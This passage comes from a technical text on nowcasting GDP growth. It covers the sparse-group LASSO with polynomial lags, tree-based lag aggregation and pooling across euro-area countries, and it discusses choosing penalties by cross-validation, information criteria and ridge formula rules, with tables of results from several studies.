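The polynomial columns of one indicator belong together, and the sparse-group LASSO uses this information. It minimises

RSS/T + 2λ [ α Σ|b| + (1 − α) Σ_G √(Σ_{j in G} b(j)²) ]

where each group G usually holds the columns of one indicator, and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the LASSO. At α = 0 it is the group LASSO, which keeps or drops whole groups. Ridge penalises the sum of squares, whereas the group term penalises its square root. The square root has a sharp corner where all coefficients in the group are zero, so it can remove an indicator completely.

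When the columns are uncorrelated, the method first soft-thresholds each coefficient by αλ. It then shortens each group's vector of thresholded coefficients by (1 − α)λ, and drops the group if the vector's length (the square root of the sum of squares) is smaller than that. The table applies this to two indicators with four columns each, at λ = 0.1.

| Method | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
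| OLS | 0.30, 0.08, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.08, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 |
| LASSO | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Group LASSO | 0.21, 0.06, 0.06, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, α = 0.5 | 0.20, 0.02, 0.02, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The LASSO drops every coefficient of 0.08. The sparse-group LASSO drops the one that belongs to indicator B but keeps those that belong to indicator A, because A's large first coefficient is evidence that the indicator matters.

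### Simulations

Babii and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data in which quarterly growth depended on its own lags and on three monthly indicators. The effects of these indicators followed smooth curves over 12 months, and another seven indicators were irrelevant. The table gives mean squared nowcast errors over 5,000 runs. The noise variance was 1, so no method could have an expected squared error below 1.

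| Indicators and quarters | OLS on 12-month averages | LASSO, free lags | LASSO, polynomial lags | Sparse-group LASSO, polynomial lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 indicators, 50 quarters | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| 10 indicators, 100 quarters | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| 10 indicators, 200 quarters | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 50 persistent indicators, 50 quarters | not feasible | 4.61 | 3.82 | 2.24 |
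| 50 persistent indicators, 100 quarters | 5.15 | 2.37 | 2.16 | 1.52 |
| 50 persistent indicators, 200 quarters | 2.62 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.32 |

With ten indicators and 100 quarters, polynomial weights and groups together cut the LASSO's error above the noise level by about half. Both changes contributed, the groups more than the weights.

The first column also shows that, with ten indicators and at least 100 quarters, OLS on simple averages did better than the LASSO on free lags. Averaging had reduced 120 lag coefficients to ten, which OLS could estimate well enough. With 50 indicators, averaging still left too many coefficients, and OLS did far worse than any of the penalised regressions.

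The design favours polynomials because the true lag weights were smooth. But the benefit doesn't come only from having fewer coefficients. With polynomials up to degree ten, each indicator has 11 columns, almost as many as it has lags, yet at 50 quarters the sparse-group LASSO still had a lower error than the LASSO on free lags (1.70 compared with 1.87).

The LASSO on free lags also recovered the shape of the weights poorly. For an indicator whose influence declined steadily at longer lags, the squared error of the LASSO's estimated curve fell only from 2.03 with 50 quarters of data to 1.95 with 200, while the sparse-group LASSO's error fell from 1.31 to 0.39.

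### US GDP, 2002 to 2017

The main test used US GDP growth from the first quarter of 2002 to the second quarter of 2017, which is 62 quarters. The target was the first official estimate, at an annualised rate, and the macroeconomic data were the figures available at the time. The panel had 118 series:

- 34 macroeconomic series from the nowcasting model of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a dynamic factor model
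- 8 financial and uncertainty series, including stock returns and bond spreads
- 76 series measuring how much attention the *Wall Street Journal* gave to topics such as recession, mortgages and oil

Babii and colleagues estimated each regression on a rolling window of 60 quarters. They gave each monthly macroeconomic series 12 lags, represented by four polynomial terms, and each financial or news series three lags, represented by three terms. This makes roughly 390 coefficients, compared with about 650 if every lag had its own coefficient. The reduction comes entirely from the macroeconomic series, since the other series have as many terms as lags. They sorted the news series into eight groups by subject, such as banks or government, instead of giving each series its own group.

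The competing ridge, LASSO and elastic net regressions estimated a separate coefficient for each lag. Cross-validation on blocks of adjacent quarters set the penalties for every method. The table gives each method's RMSFE relative to that of a first-order autoregression, AR(1), which was 2.06 percentage points.

| Model | Two months before quarter-end | One month before | Quarter-end |
|---|---|---|---|
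| OLS on one principal component | 0.982 | 1.028 | 0.988 |
| Ridge, free lags | 0.918 | 0.940 | 0.939 |
| LASSO, free lags | 0.996 | 1.044 | 1.014 |
| Elastic net, free lags | 0.907 | 0.990 | 0.947 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, all 118 series | 0.779 | 0.672 | 0.696 |
| Sparse-group LASSO, 34 macroeconomic series | 0.739 | 0.725 | 0.701 |
| New York Fed model | 0.946 | 0.805 | 0.707 |
| Median professional forecaster | – | 0.639 | – |

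The three standard penalties barely improved on the autoregression, and the LASSO did slightly worse at two of the three horizons. The elastic net was more accurate than the LASSO at all three horizons, but more accurate than ridge only at the first. One month before the end of the quarter, the sparse-group LASSO's error was 32 percent lower than the elastic net's and close to that of the professional forecasters.

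Most of the sparse-group LASSO's advantage over the autoregression came from the structure it placed on the predictors. Measured from the best standard penalty at each horizon, that structure accounts for 58 percent of the total reduction in RMSFE two months before quarter-end, 82 percent one month before and 80 percent at quarter-end. Adding the financial and news series to the macroeconomic ones mattered less. It made the first nowcast worse, improved the second and hardly changed the third. When Babii and colleagues removed only the financial series in a later version of the paper, the results became slightly worse.

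The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the polynomials from that of the groups, because no competing method used polynomial lags without groups. Both helped in the simulations. The short window probably also hurt the free-lag regressions. Uematsu and Tanaka's LASSO also left its lags free but had up to 227 quarters of data, and its relative RMSFE was about 0.75 to 0.77. They used revised data and a longer autoregression as the benchmark, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that free lags do less harm with a longer history.

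The next table gives Diebold-Mariano statistics comparing each alternative method with the sparse-group LASSO on all 118 series. Positive values mean the sparse-group LASSO was more accurate, and values above 1.96 are significant at the 5 percent level. The second figure in each cell excludes the recession of 2008 and 2009.

| Rival | Two months before quarter-end | One month before | Quarter-end |
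|---|---|---|---|
| OLS on one principal component | 2.77 / 2.98 | 3.67 / 3.40 | 3.40 / 3.16 |
| Ridge | 1.07 / 0.28 | 2.06 / 1.98 | 1.95 / 1.20 |
| LASSO | 1.28 / −0.29 | 2.00 / 1.50 | 1.77 / 0.52 |
| Elastic net | 0.98 / 0.04 | 2.51 / 2.86 | 2.03 / 1.40 |
| New York Fed model | 2.04 / 2.35 | 1.43 / 1.34 | 0.16 / 0.16 |

OLS on one principal component, the only unrestricted regression in the test, was significantly worse than the sparse-group LASSO at every horizon, whether or not the recession was included. The evidence against the other penalties is weaker. With the recession excluded, the sparse-group LASSO had no measurable advantage over them two months before the end of the quarter, but its advantage over ridge and the elastic net was still significant one month before.

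Against the New York Fed model, the gain was significant only at the earliest horizon. Babii and colleagues also call the gain one month before quarter-end significant, but the test statistic of 1.43 does not support that. A joint test over the three horizons gives a p-value of 0.042 for the whole period and 0.056 without the recession.

The sparse-group LASSO selected macroeconomic series more often than financial or news series, and it selected more series as the quarter progressed. The financial and news data helped most during the financial crisis.

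### Letting the data choose the averaging

With polynomial weights, the influence of an indicator's values changes smoothly with their age. Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms (2026), in *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions*, propose StarTime, a method that instead selects whether an indicator's monthly values enter separately or as a quarterly or longer average.

StarTime arranges the lags in a tree. With six monthly lags, the months are the leaves, two quarters form the next level and the half-year is the root. Each point of the tree has a parameter γ, and the coefficient of a month is the sum of the parameters on its path to the root:

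b(month 3) = γ(month 3) + γ(first quarter) + γ(half-year)

The method minimises RSS/T plus two LASSO penalties, one on the tree parameters and one on the lag coefficients. If the three months of a quarter each have a coefficient of 0.2, three separate monthly parameters add up to 0.6, whereas one quarterly parameter of 0.2 gives the same coefficients with a third of the tree penalty. The tree penalty therefore favours equal coefficients within a quarter, unless separating them improves the fit enough to offset the larger penalty. A variant re-estimates the selected averages and lags by OLS, as post-LASSO does.

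In simulations, Corillon and colleagues found that StarTime estimated the coefficients much more accurately than a penalised regression on polynomial lags when all 12 months had equal weights. It was still slightly more accurate when the weights changed smoothly, even though its tree cannot reproduce such weights exactly.

They then nowcast US GDP growth with data from 1992 to mid-2025. The full panel had 398 columns from 30 series, some of them daily or weekly. A smaller panel had 49 columns from 11 hand-picked series, including GDP. The table shows RMSFEs relative to an AR(1), calculated from their mean squared errors for 105-quarter rolling windows. The errors imply a test period of 26 quarters, eight of them in 2020 and 2021.

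| Panel and method | All quarters | 2020–2021 | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 columns: StarTime | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| StarTime, re-estimated by OLS | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Polynomial lags | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 398 columns: StarTime | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.39 |
| StarTime, re-estimated by OLS | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Polynomial lags | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

StarTime's advantage came entirely from the pandemic quarters. In the other 18 quarters, it was no more accurate than polynomial lags on the small panel and less accurate than the autoregression on the full panel. A statistical comparison of all the models found none clearly better than the rest, even without the pandemic quarters. The hand-picked panel gave more accurate nowcasts overall than the full one for every method.

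The competing model was probably a LASSO on polynomial lags rather than the full sparse-group LASSO. Corillon and colleagues set its mixing parameter to one, which removes the group term in the notation of Babii and colleagues. The exercise also used revised data and ignored publication delays, so all the errors are probably lower than a forecaster would have achieved at the time.

The selected lags are easy to interpret. On the small panel, StarTime combined the three months of manufacturers' new orders into a quarterly figure in 96 percent of the windows, and did the same for building permits in 65 percent. It always kept the first month of the quarter for payrolls and industrial production, but it kept the later months in 85 percent of the windows for payrolls and only 35 percent for industrial production. Corillon and colleagues suggest that early data determine the direction of the quarter.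 A simpler explanation is that growth in the first month has the largest weight in the calculation of quarterly growth.

### Pooling countries

Grouping lags eases the shortage of data by reducing the number of coefficients. Another way to ease it is to estimate the same coefficients from several countries at once. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 19 countries then in the euro area, using 64 macroeconomic and financial series and indicators based on news articles, again with polynomial lags and the sparse-group LASSO.

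Pooling lowers estimation variance, because each coefficient is estimated from up to 19 times as many observations, but it adds bias if an indicator's effect differs between countries. In simulations with ten countries, 35 periods and 50 predictors, separate regressions had a mean squared error 61 percent above that of the pooled regression when the countries were identical, and 15 percent below it when the countries differed most. With 500 predictors, the pooled regression was 11 percent better even when the countries differed most, because variance mattered more than bias.

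Their theory assumes that the countries' data are independent, which is unrealistic for economies that share a currency and a business cycle. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Factor-Augmented Machine Learning Panel Regressions*, relax this assumption by adding unpenalised common factors to the regression. These capture shocks that affect many countries together, while the sparse-group penalty selects among the individual series. Apart from constants, they bound the squared prediction error by

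[m · log(eK/m) + s · log(e·d/s)] / (NT)

where N is the number of countries, K the number of groups, m the number of relevant groups, s the number of nonzero coefficients and d the number of columns in the m largest groups. The first term is the cost of finding the right groups, and the second is the cost of finding the right columns within them. With 35 indicators of four columns each, of which three matter in full, the numerator is about 22. The corresponding expression for the LASSO, s · log(ep/s), is about 41.

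The euro-area test covered 2016 to 2022 and used the data available at the time. The benchmark was a sparse-group LASSO regression of euro-area growth on euro-area aggregates. The other methods nowcast each country and then combined the results, using the weights that best reproduced past euro-area growth. The table shows their RMSFEs relative to the benchmark.

| Period and method | Two months before quarter-end | One month before | Quarter-end |
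|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022: pooled | 0.661 | 0.722 | 0.663 |
| Pooled, with separate GDP lags | 0.684 | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Separate regression for each country | 0.799 | 1.046 | 0.835 |
| 2016–2019: pooled | 1.640 | 1.883 | 2.168 |
| Pooled, with separate GDP lags | 1.684 | 1.584 | 1.835 |
| Separate regression for each country | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.743 |

Pooling reduced the error by about a third over the whole period but raised it by at least 58 percent before the pandemic. The results for the whole period are almost no guide to accuracy in ordinary times, because the 16 quarters before the pandemic account for no more than 0.2 percent of the benchmark's total squared error. The benchmark's RMSFE was about 0.2 percentage points up to 2019 and between 3.4 and 5.0 over the whole period.

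The results for the earlier period are consistent with the trade-off between bias and variance. When Babii and colleagues pooled only France, Germany, Italy and Spain, the relative RMSFE for 2016 to 2019 was between 0.82 and 0.98, far lower than with all 19 countries. Differences among the 19 may have made common coefficients a poor fit in calm years. In the pandemic, when every economy contracted and recovered at about the same time, common coefficients may have caused less error. Babii and colleagues also cite the timely business surveys of some smaller countries, especially Belgium.

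A single regression on every country's indicators did worse. Its error was 50 to 114 percent above the benchmark's over the whole period, so the penalty did not prevent the extra indicators from making the nowcasts less accurate.

Combining three of the models reduced the error in both periods, with relative RMSFEs between 0.69 and 0.83. News indicators contributed between 0.01 and 0.06 of that improvement. However, Babii and colleagues chose the three models partly because each had done well in one of the periods, a choice that a forecaster in 2016 could not have made.

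## Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

The best penalties in the worked examples depended on the true coefficients and the noise variance, which a forecaster does not know. Cross-validation estimates the best λ from past data. The forecaster fits the model on part of the sample with many values of λ, measures how well each version predicts the quarters left out, and keeps the λ with the smallest error.

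### The procedure

At each nowcast date, the forecaster takes only the data available on that date and follows these steps:

1. Choose a grid of candidate values for λ and, for the elastic net, for the mixing parameter α.
2. Divide the past quarters into K groups, called folds.
3. Set one fold aside. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each indicator from the remaining quarters, standardise all quarters with them, and fit the model on the remaining quarters for every candidate.
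4. Predict growth in the fold set aside and record the squared errors.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds.
6. Average the squared errors for each candidate and choose the candidate with the lowest average.
7. Standardise again with all past quarters, refit the model on them with the chosen values, and make the nowcast.

The average in step 6 is

CV(λ, α) = (1/T) Σₖ Σ_{t in fold k} (y(t) − ŷ₋ₖ(t))²

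where ŷ₋ₖ(t) is the prediction for quarter t from the fit that left out fold k. *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* (2020) describes a grid search of this kind with five folds drawn at random.

For the LASSO, the grid can follow the solution path described earlier, often with 100 values evenly spaced on a log scale. Ridge has no natural starting point for the grid, but the range in which De Mol and colleagues found good forecasts corresponds to λ between 0.5p/T and 10p/T, or 0.7 to 14 for 420 columns and 300 quarters. If the lowest error lies at the edge of the grid, the grid is probably too narrow.

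With 100 values of λ, five values of α and five folds, each nowcast date needs 2,500 fits, and a test over 62 quarters needs 155,000. Algorithms that compute the whole path of solutions keep the computing time manageable.

### Leaks that flatter a model

A leak is any use of information that the forecaster would not have had at the time. Leaks make a model look more accurate than it would have been and can distort the choice of λ.

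Standardising with the full sample is a common way to leak future data into training. Suppose the pandemic doubled the standard deviation of a series. Dividing the earlier quarters by the new standard deviation halves their values, so the coefficient has to be twice as large to have the same effect, and ridge penalises it four times as heavily. A model for 2015 would then depend on data from 2020. *Beyond Greenwashing* (2026), a study of sovereign capital flows, avoids this by computing the standardisation from the training window alone. It also replaces random folds with forward validation, so that the model never trains on future data to predict the past.

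Preselecting indicators on the full sample does more damage. Suppose a forecaster has 420 series that are all unrelated to growth and to each other, and keeps the one with the highest correlation with growth over 60 quarters. That correlation will typically be about 0.4 by chance. If the forecaster cross-validates only the regression on the selected series, the regression's RMSFE will appear to be about 7 percent below that of the historical mean. Repeating the preselection inside step 3, without the fold set aside, avoids this problem.

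Ignoring publication delays is a third source of data leakage. Held-out quarters need the same pattern of missing data as the current quarter, in both the indicators and the lags of GDP.

Finally, a researcher may tune on the test period by trying several values of α, lag lengths or estimation windows and reporting the one with the lowest test error. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their test errors vary independently around the same value, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of that value. The best of them will, on average, look about 9 percent better than it is. A fair test therefore needs cross-validation inside each estimation sample and a separate set of later quarters for the final score.

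### Four ways to hold out quarters

Suppose the estimation sample has 60 quarters, as in Babii and colleagues' test on US GDP. Random folds split the quarters into five random groups of 12. Adjacent blocks hold out quarters 1 to 12, then 13 to 24, and so on. Blocks with a gap also discard the quarters on either side of the held-out block. Rolling-origin validation scores each λ with the expanding-window method described earlier, fitting only on past quarters.

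With a four-quarter gap, holding out quarters 25 to 36 also removes quarters 21 to 24 and 37 to 40. This leaves 60 − 12 − 8 = 40 quarters for fitting. The first and last blocks have a gap on one side only, so holding out either one leaves 44.

| Method | Quarters used for fitting | Quarters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 48 | 60 |
| Adjacent blocks | 48 | 60 |
| Blocks with a four-quarter gap | 40 or 44 | 60 |
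| Rolling origin, starting after 30 quarters | 30 to 59 | 30 |

The gap matters because neighbouring rows of the regression overlap. With 12 monthly lags, two rows less than four quarters apart share some monthly values. If the regression also includes four lags of GDP growth, the row four quarters after a held-out quarter contains that quarter's growth as a predictor. A four-quarter gap removes both kinds of overlap.

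Fitting on fewer quarters makes the chosen λ slightly too large. By the earlier formula λ = pσ²/(TS), the best ridge penalty for 40 quarters is 1.5 times the best one for 60, so the forecaster can multiply the chosen λ by 40/60 before refitting. The LASSO's best λ is roughly proportional to 1/√T, which makes the factor about 0.82. (Ridge software that penalises the undivided RSS needs no correction, because Tλ does not depend on T.)

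Rolling-origin validation avoids using the future to predict the past, but in this example it scores only the more recent half of the quarters, which makes the standard error of its average squared error about 40 percent larger. Choosing λ on recent quarters alone is useful if the economy has changed, but otherwise it wastes data. The Stata package *lassopack* (Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer, 2019) offers both K-fold and rolling validation. The rolling version lets the user set how many periods ahead to predict, which should match the gap between the latest published GDP figure and the quarter of interest.

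### When ordinary folds remain valid

Random folds seem wrong for a time series because the model predicts some quarters using data from later ones. Whether this affects the choice of λ depends largely on the errors' autocorrelation, meaning their correlation across quarters.

For a given λ, a ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the growth rates in the fitting sample. Let w(t, s) be the weight of quarter s in the forecast for quarter t. The expected squared error for a held-out quarter is then

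σ² + excess forecast error − 2 Σₛ w(t, s) · Cov[u(t), u(s)]

If the errors are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the validation error is a fair estimate. Suppose instead that the errors of neighbouring quarters have a correlation of 0.5, and that the quarters just before and after t each have a weight of 0.2 in the forecast for t. If both quarters are in the fitting sample, the last term lowers the validation error by 0.4σ².

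When errors are autocorrelated, random folds can choose a λ that is too small. With 60 quarters in five random folds, each neighbour of a held-out quarter is in the fitting sample 81 percent of the time. A lighter penalty lets the model follow those neighbours more closely, which can lower the validation error. Most of that gain would disappear in a real nowcast, since the next quarter has not happened and the previous quarter's GDP may be unpublished. With blocks of adjacent quarters, the problem is mostly limited to the edges of each block, and leaving a gap between the block and the fitting sample reduces it further.

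Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo proved in 2018 that K-fold cross-validation is valid for autoregressive models whose errors are uncorrelated, even though the training data include held-out values as lags. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, use this condition to explain when K-fold should perform poorly. A forecaster can check the condition by testing the residuals for autocorrelation, and can add lags of growth if the test finds any.

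They also compared the methods on real data by forecasting five monthly US series, including industrial production, unemployment and consumer prices, at horizons from one month to two years. The test period, 1980 to 2017, gave 456 forecasts per horizon, and the larger models used 134 indicators. K-fold cross-validation and the BIC did better on average than rolling-origin validation and the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The main results also held for quarterly targets and for a large Canadian dataset.

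This is good evidence that using all the data matters more for choosing a penalty than respecting time order. It is weaker evidence for a short GDP sample, because the first forecasts in the main test already had about 240 months of history. The averages also cover many kinds of model, some nonlinear. For 60 quarters of GDP growth and a regression with overlapping lags, adjacent blocks are a reasonable compromise, with a gap if the residuals are autocorrelated.

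### Why the best λ for prediction keeps too many series

Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016), in *On Cross-Validated Lasso*, proved that K-fold cross-validation chooses a nearly optimal λ for the LASSO. With normal errors, their bound on the squared error is the earlier s · log(p)/T, which is the best possible rate, multiplied by a constant and by log(pT), which is about 12 with 420 predictors and 300 quarters. The log(pT) factor comes from their proof, which has to allow for λ being chosen from the data. The theorem allows far more predictors than observations, but it assumes a random sample of independent observations, so it does not cover quarterly time series.

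In their simulations, cross-validation did much better than that factor of 12 might suggest. They used 100 or 400 observations and 40, 100 or 400 predictors, four of which affected the outcome. With five folds, the average error of the cross-validated LASSO was close to the lowest error that any fixed λ achieved. But it selected too many predictors, usually between 5 and 30 when there were 100 observations and 40 predictors.

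Cross-validation measures only forecast error, and a λ large enough to exclude every irrelevant predictor shrinks the useful coefficients too much. In most of the simulated designs, more than 99 percent of samples had a cross-validated λ below the largest chance covariance between a predictor and the noise.

The table shows the trade-off in the earlier panel of five useful and 95 irrelevant series, with average results for four values of λ.

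| λ | How the forecaster might arrive at it | Irrelevant series kept | Excess forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.040σ | Penalty too light | 46 | 0.116σ² |
| 0.081σ | Lowest forecast error | 15 | 0.068σ² |
| 0.166σ | One-standard-error rule | 0.4 | 0.155σ² |
| 0.209σ | Theoretical rule | 0.03 | 0.235σ² |

Chetverikov and colleagues tested the theoretical rule in the last row against cross-validation. The rule sets λ to 1.1σ/√T times a high quantile of the normal distribution, chosen so that λ will probably exceed all the chance covariances. In most of their simulations, its error was much larger than cross-validation's. Ahrens and colleagues likewise expect such rules to produce small models that may predict less well, and recommend them more for selecting control variables than for forecasting.

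The one-standard-error rule chooses the largest λ whose cross-validation error is no more than one standard error above the minimum, with the standard error computed at that minimum. In this panel the rule removes nearly all the irrelevant series but raises the RMSFE by about 4 percent. It is useful if the forecaster wants a short list of indicators to explain or monitor. For the nowcast itself, the λ with the lowest cross-validation error is the better choice on average.

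### Generalised cross-validation and information criteria

Ridge allows a shortcut that needs only one fit for each λ. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are quarters. For ridge with fixed standardisation, the error for a held-out quarter equals its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h(t), where h(t) is the weight of quarter t in its own fitted value. Generalised cross-validation, which Ferrara and Simoni used for their search data, replaces each h(t) with the average, df(λ)/T:

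GCV(λ) = (RSS/T) / (1 − df(λ)/T)²

Here df(λ) is the effective degrees of freedom, plus one if the model estimates an intercept. For OLS with 50 predictors and 100 quarters, the average squared residual is about 0.5σ². Dividing it by 0.5² gives 2σ², close to the true expected squared forecast error of 2.02σ² given by the OLS formula.

Autocorrelated errors are a bigger problem for generalised cross-validation than for random folds, because leaving out one quarter at a time always keeps both neighbouring quarters in the fitting sample.

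Information criteria also estimate forecast error from a single fit. They add a charge for degrees of freedom to a measure of fit:

T · log(RSS/T) + c · df(λ)

The AIC sets c = 2 and the BIC sets c = log(T), which is 4.1 for 60 quarters and 5.7 for 300. For the LASSO, the number of nonzero coefficients is an unbiased estimate of the degrees of freedom. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues note that leave-one-out cross-validation and the AIC are equivalent in large samples if the models are correctly specified, so cross-validation has no automatic advantage from being "out of sample". *From Cross-Validation to SURE* (Adusumilli, Kasy and Wilson, 2026) similarly links leave-one-out tuning in large samples to tuning by Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which, like the AIC, corrects the in-sample fit for the model's flexibility. The paper's formula shows how the tuned model's error depends on the true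 coefficients, rather than giving only a worst-case bound.

These approximations can fail badly in large panels. If 60 quarters of growth are regressed by OLS on 55 irrelevant predictors, the expected average squared residual is only 5/60 of the noise variance. The first term of the AIC then falls by about 149, while the penalty for 55 coefficients is 110, so the AIC would select the model with all 55 predictors over one with none. The BIC would not, because its penalty is 225. A forecaster who uses the AIC with many predictors should limit the size of the model or use a version corrected for small samples. Ahrens and colleagues add that information criteria are less robust than cross-validation when errors are dependent or their variance changes over time.

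### Flat and noisy error curves

Even with the right folds, cross-validation can locate the best λ only roughly in a short sample. In the earlier example with two correlated predictors and 60 quarters, the expected RMSFE at λ = 0.05 was only 0.1 percent higher than at the best λ, 0.11, a difference too small to give a clear minimum in a sample that short.

The noise is much larger than the differences. If the forecast errors are normal, the average of 60 squared errors has a standard error of about 0.18σ². Part of this noise cancels when the forecaster compares two penalties on the same quarters, because the same shocks affect both forecasts. If δ is the typical difference between the two forecasts, the standard error of the difference between their average squared errors is roughly

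2σδ/√T

For λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 in the example, δ is about 0.15σ, so this standard error is 0.04σ², more than twice the true difference in expected squared error of 0.017σ². With 60 quarters of validation data, the worse penalty, 0.5, would therefore have the lower validation error in about a third of samples.

When the forecaster adds a quarter and repeats the procedure, one unusual growth rate can cause a large change in the λ that minimizes the cross-validation error. With random folds, λ can jump even when the data stay the same, because each new draw changes the folds. Such a jump usually changes a ridge forecast little, because the error curve is flat. But it can greatly change which indicators the LASSO selects, and the nowcast may then move for reasons unrelated to the latest data. The minimum is even harder to find when the signals are weak.

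The forecaster can make λ more stable by averaging the error curves from many random divisions into folds, choosing λ once a year instead of every quarter, or averaging the forecasts from a range of good penalties. Averaging over divisions removes only the noise from drawing the folds at random, since all the divisions use the same 60 quarters. A more drastic option is to choose λ on an early period and then keep it fixed.

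### A penalty chosen on 1980–1999 and tested afterwards

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, took that last approach with 130 monthly US predictors and data starting in 1960. Their main target was the change in the unemployment rate one month ahead. They re-estimated the coefficients every month on an expanding window, chose the penalty that gave the best forecasts for 1980 to 1999, and kept it fixed for a test from 2000 to 2024.

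They forecast several quantiles of the change in unemployment instead of its mean. The 95th percentile, for example, is the level the change should exceed only 5 percent of the time. For the quantile τ, the loss is τ times the absolute error when the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ times the absolute error when it is below. For the median, this is half the absolute error. Their linear model adds a ridge penalty to this loss, and the nonlinear versions are small neural networks with the same type of penalty.

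To compare penalties across such different models, they defined a complexity index:

r = variance of fitted forecasts with the penalty / variance of fitted forecasts without it

The fitted forecasts come from the sample before 1980. An index of 0 means full shrinkage, where the forecast is a constant based on past outcomes, and an index of 1 means no shrinkage. This approach extends the method of De Mol and colleagues, who also chose the ridge penalty based on how closely the model fitted an early sample.

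The table shows the percentage change in loss for the linear model, compared with full shrinkage. Negative numbers mean that the predictors helped.

| Complexity index | Median, 1980–1999 | Median, 2000–2024 | 95th percentile, 1980–1999 | 95th percentile, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −5.6 | −4.3 | −22.6 | −26.8 |
| 0.2 | −7.0 | −7.0 | −22.6 | −28.2 |
| 0.4 | −4.2 | −2.0 | −15.6 | −27.2 |
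| 0.5 | −0.2 | +2.3 | −2.5 | −24.2 |
| 0.7 | +4.9 | +8.4 | +15.9 | −2.8 |
| 1.0 | +11.1 | +13.2 | +32.7 | +28.3 |

Heavy but incomplete shrinkage worked best in both periods. Without a penalty, the 130 predictors made the forecasts worse than a constant. An index of 0.2 reduced the loss for the median by 7 percent in both periods. For the 95th percentile, 0.2 was best on the early sample and close to the best in the later test, where an index of 0.3 reduced the loss most, by 29.5 percent. A penalty chosen on data up to 1999 therefore worked well over the next 25 years, which included the financial crisis and the pandemic.

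The best penalty depends on how much the predictors can explain. The predictors were quite informative about large rises in unemployment, so the forecasts of the 95th percentile in the later period beat the constant even at an index of 0.7. They helped much less with the 5th percentile, where the largest gains were 1.5 percent in the early period and 7.5 percent in the later one. Removing the penalty from the 5th percentile forecasts raised the loss by 40 and 73 percent.

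The gains for the median are also less certain than they appear in the table. At an index of 0.2, the gain in the later period was about 1.6 times its standard error, compared with 2.2 times for the 95th percentile.

Once the penalty was well chosen, the neural networks' forecasts were nearly identical to the linear model's. Without a penalty, they performed worse than the linear model. At an index of 1, their loss for the median in 2000–2024 was 50 percent above the constant's, compared with 13 percent for the linear model.

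Chi and colleagues found that forecasts fitted by squared error became erratic after the pandemic began, while those fitted with their quantile loss stayed stable. The same problem can affect cross-validation scored by squared error, where a few extreme quarters can determine λ for years afterwards.

The study forecasts unemployment one month ahead rather than nowcasting GDP, and it leaves out release delays, data revisions and the mix of monthly and quarterly data. It chooses the penalty using 240 monthly outcomes from 1980 to 1999. Someone nowcasting GDP would have only 80 quarterly outcomes over the same period, and so would estimate the best penalty less precisely.

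### Choosing ridge's λ from a formula

Another way to avoid noisy validation errors is to calculate the expected forecast error for each λ and choose the λ that minimises it. This requires an assumption about the unknown coefficients. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (Montiel Olea, Strong and colleagues, 2026) proposes two such rules. One minimises the average excess error over a prior distribution for the coefficients. The other minimises the worst excess error possible when the sum of squared coefficients is at most a given limit.

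For uncorrelated, standardised predictors, both rules have the same simple form:

λ = tr(Ω) / (T · R)

R is the expected sum of squared coefficients in the average rule and the upper limit on that sum in the worst-case rule. The matrix Ω measures the variance of x(t)u(t), the products of predictors and errors, including their correlation over time. If the errors have constant variance and no autocorrelation, tr(Ω) is pσ² and the average rule becomes λ = pσ²/(TS), the formula derived earlier from the prior belief about ridge coefficients.

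The rule's new feature is that it allows for autocorrelation. Suppose that each indicator has a correlation of 0.8 with its value in the previous quarter, and that the errors, independent of the indicators, have a correlation of 0.4. The products of indicator and error then have an autocorrelation of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and tr(Ω) is (1 + 0.32)/(1 − 0.32) = 1.94 times as large as without autocorrelation. The rule nearly doubles λ because autocorrelated data contain less information about the coefficients. Cross-validation with ordinary folds may instead choose too small a λ. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees for cross-validation are unclear when errors are autocorrelated or their variance changes.

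With correlated predictors there is no simple formula, but the forecaster can evaluate the expected error on the same grid that cross-validation uses. If Ω = σ²Σ and the coefficients have a prior variance of τ², the average rule minimises

Σᵢ [ τ² dᵢ · (λ/(dᵢ + λ))² + (σ²/T) · (dᵢ/(dᵢ + λ))² ]

where dᵢ is the variance of principal component i. These are the same bias and variance terms as in the earlier analysis of ridge, with τ² in place of each unknown squared coefficient. The worst-case rule assumes instead that all the signal lies in the component where ridge has the most bias.

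In a simulation with ten uncorrelated predictors and 500 to 3,000 observations, Montiel Olea and colleagues found that leave-one-out cross-validation gave an excess error about 20 percent higher than the worst-case rule did. The rule gave a λ close to 1, the theoretical value, while the cross-validated λ varied widely from sample to sample. However, the comparison unfairly favored the rule, because they set the limit equal to the true size of the coefficients. The practical gain was also tiny, since the excess error at λ = 1 is only 0.01σ² with 500 observations, and 20 percent more would raise the RMSFE by about 0.1 percent.

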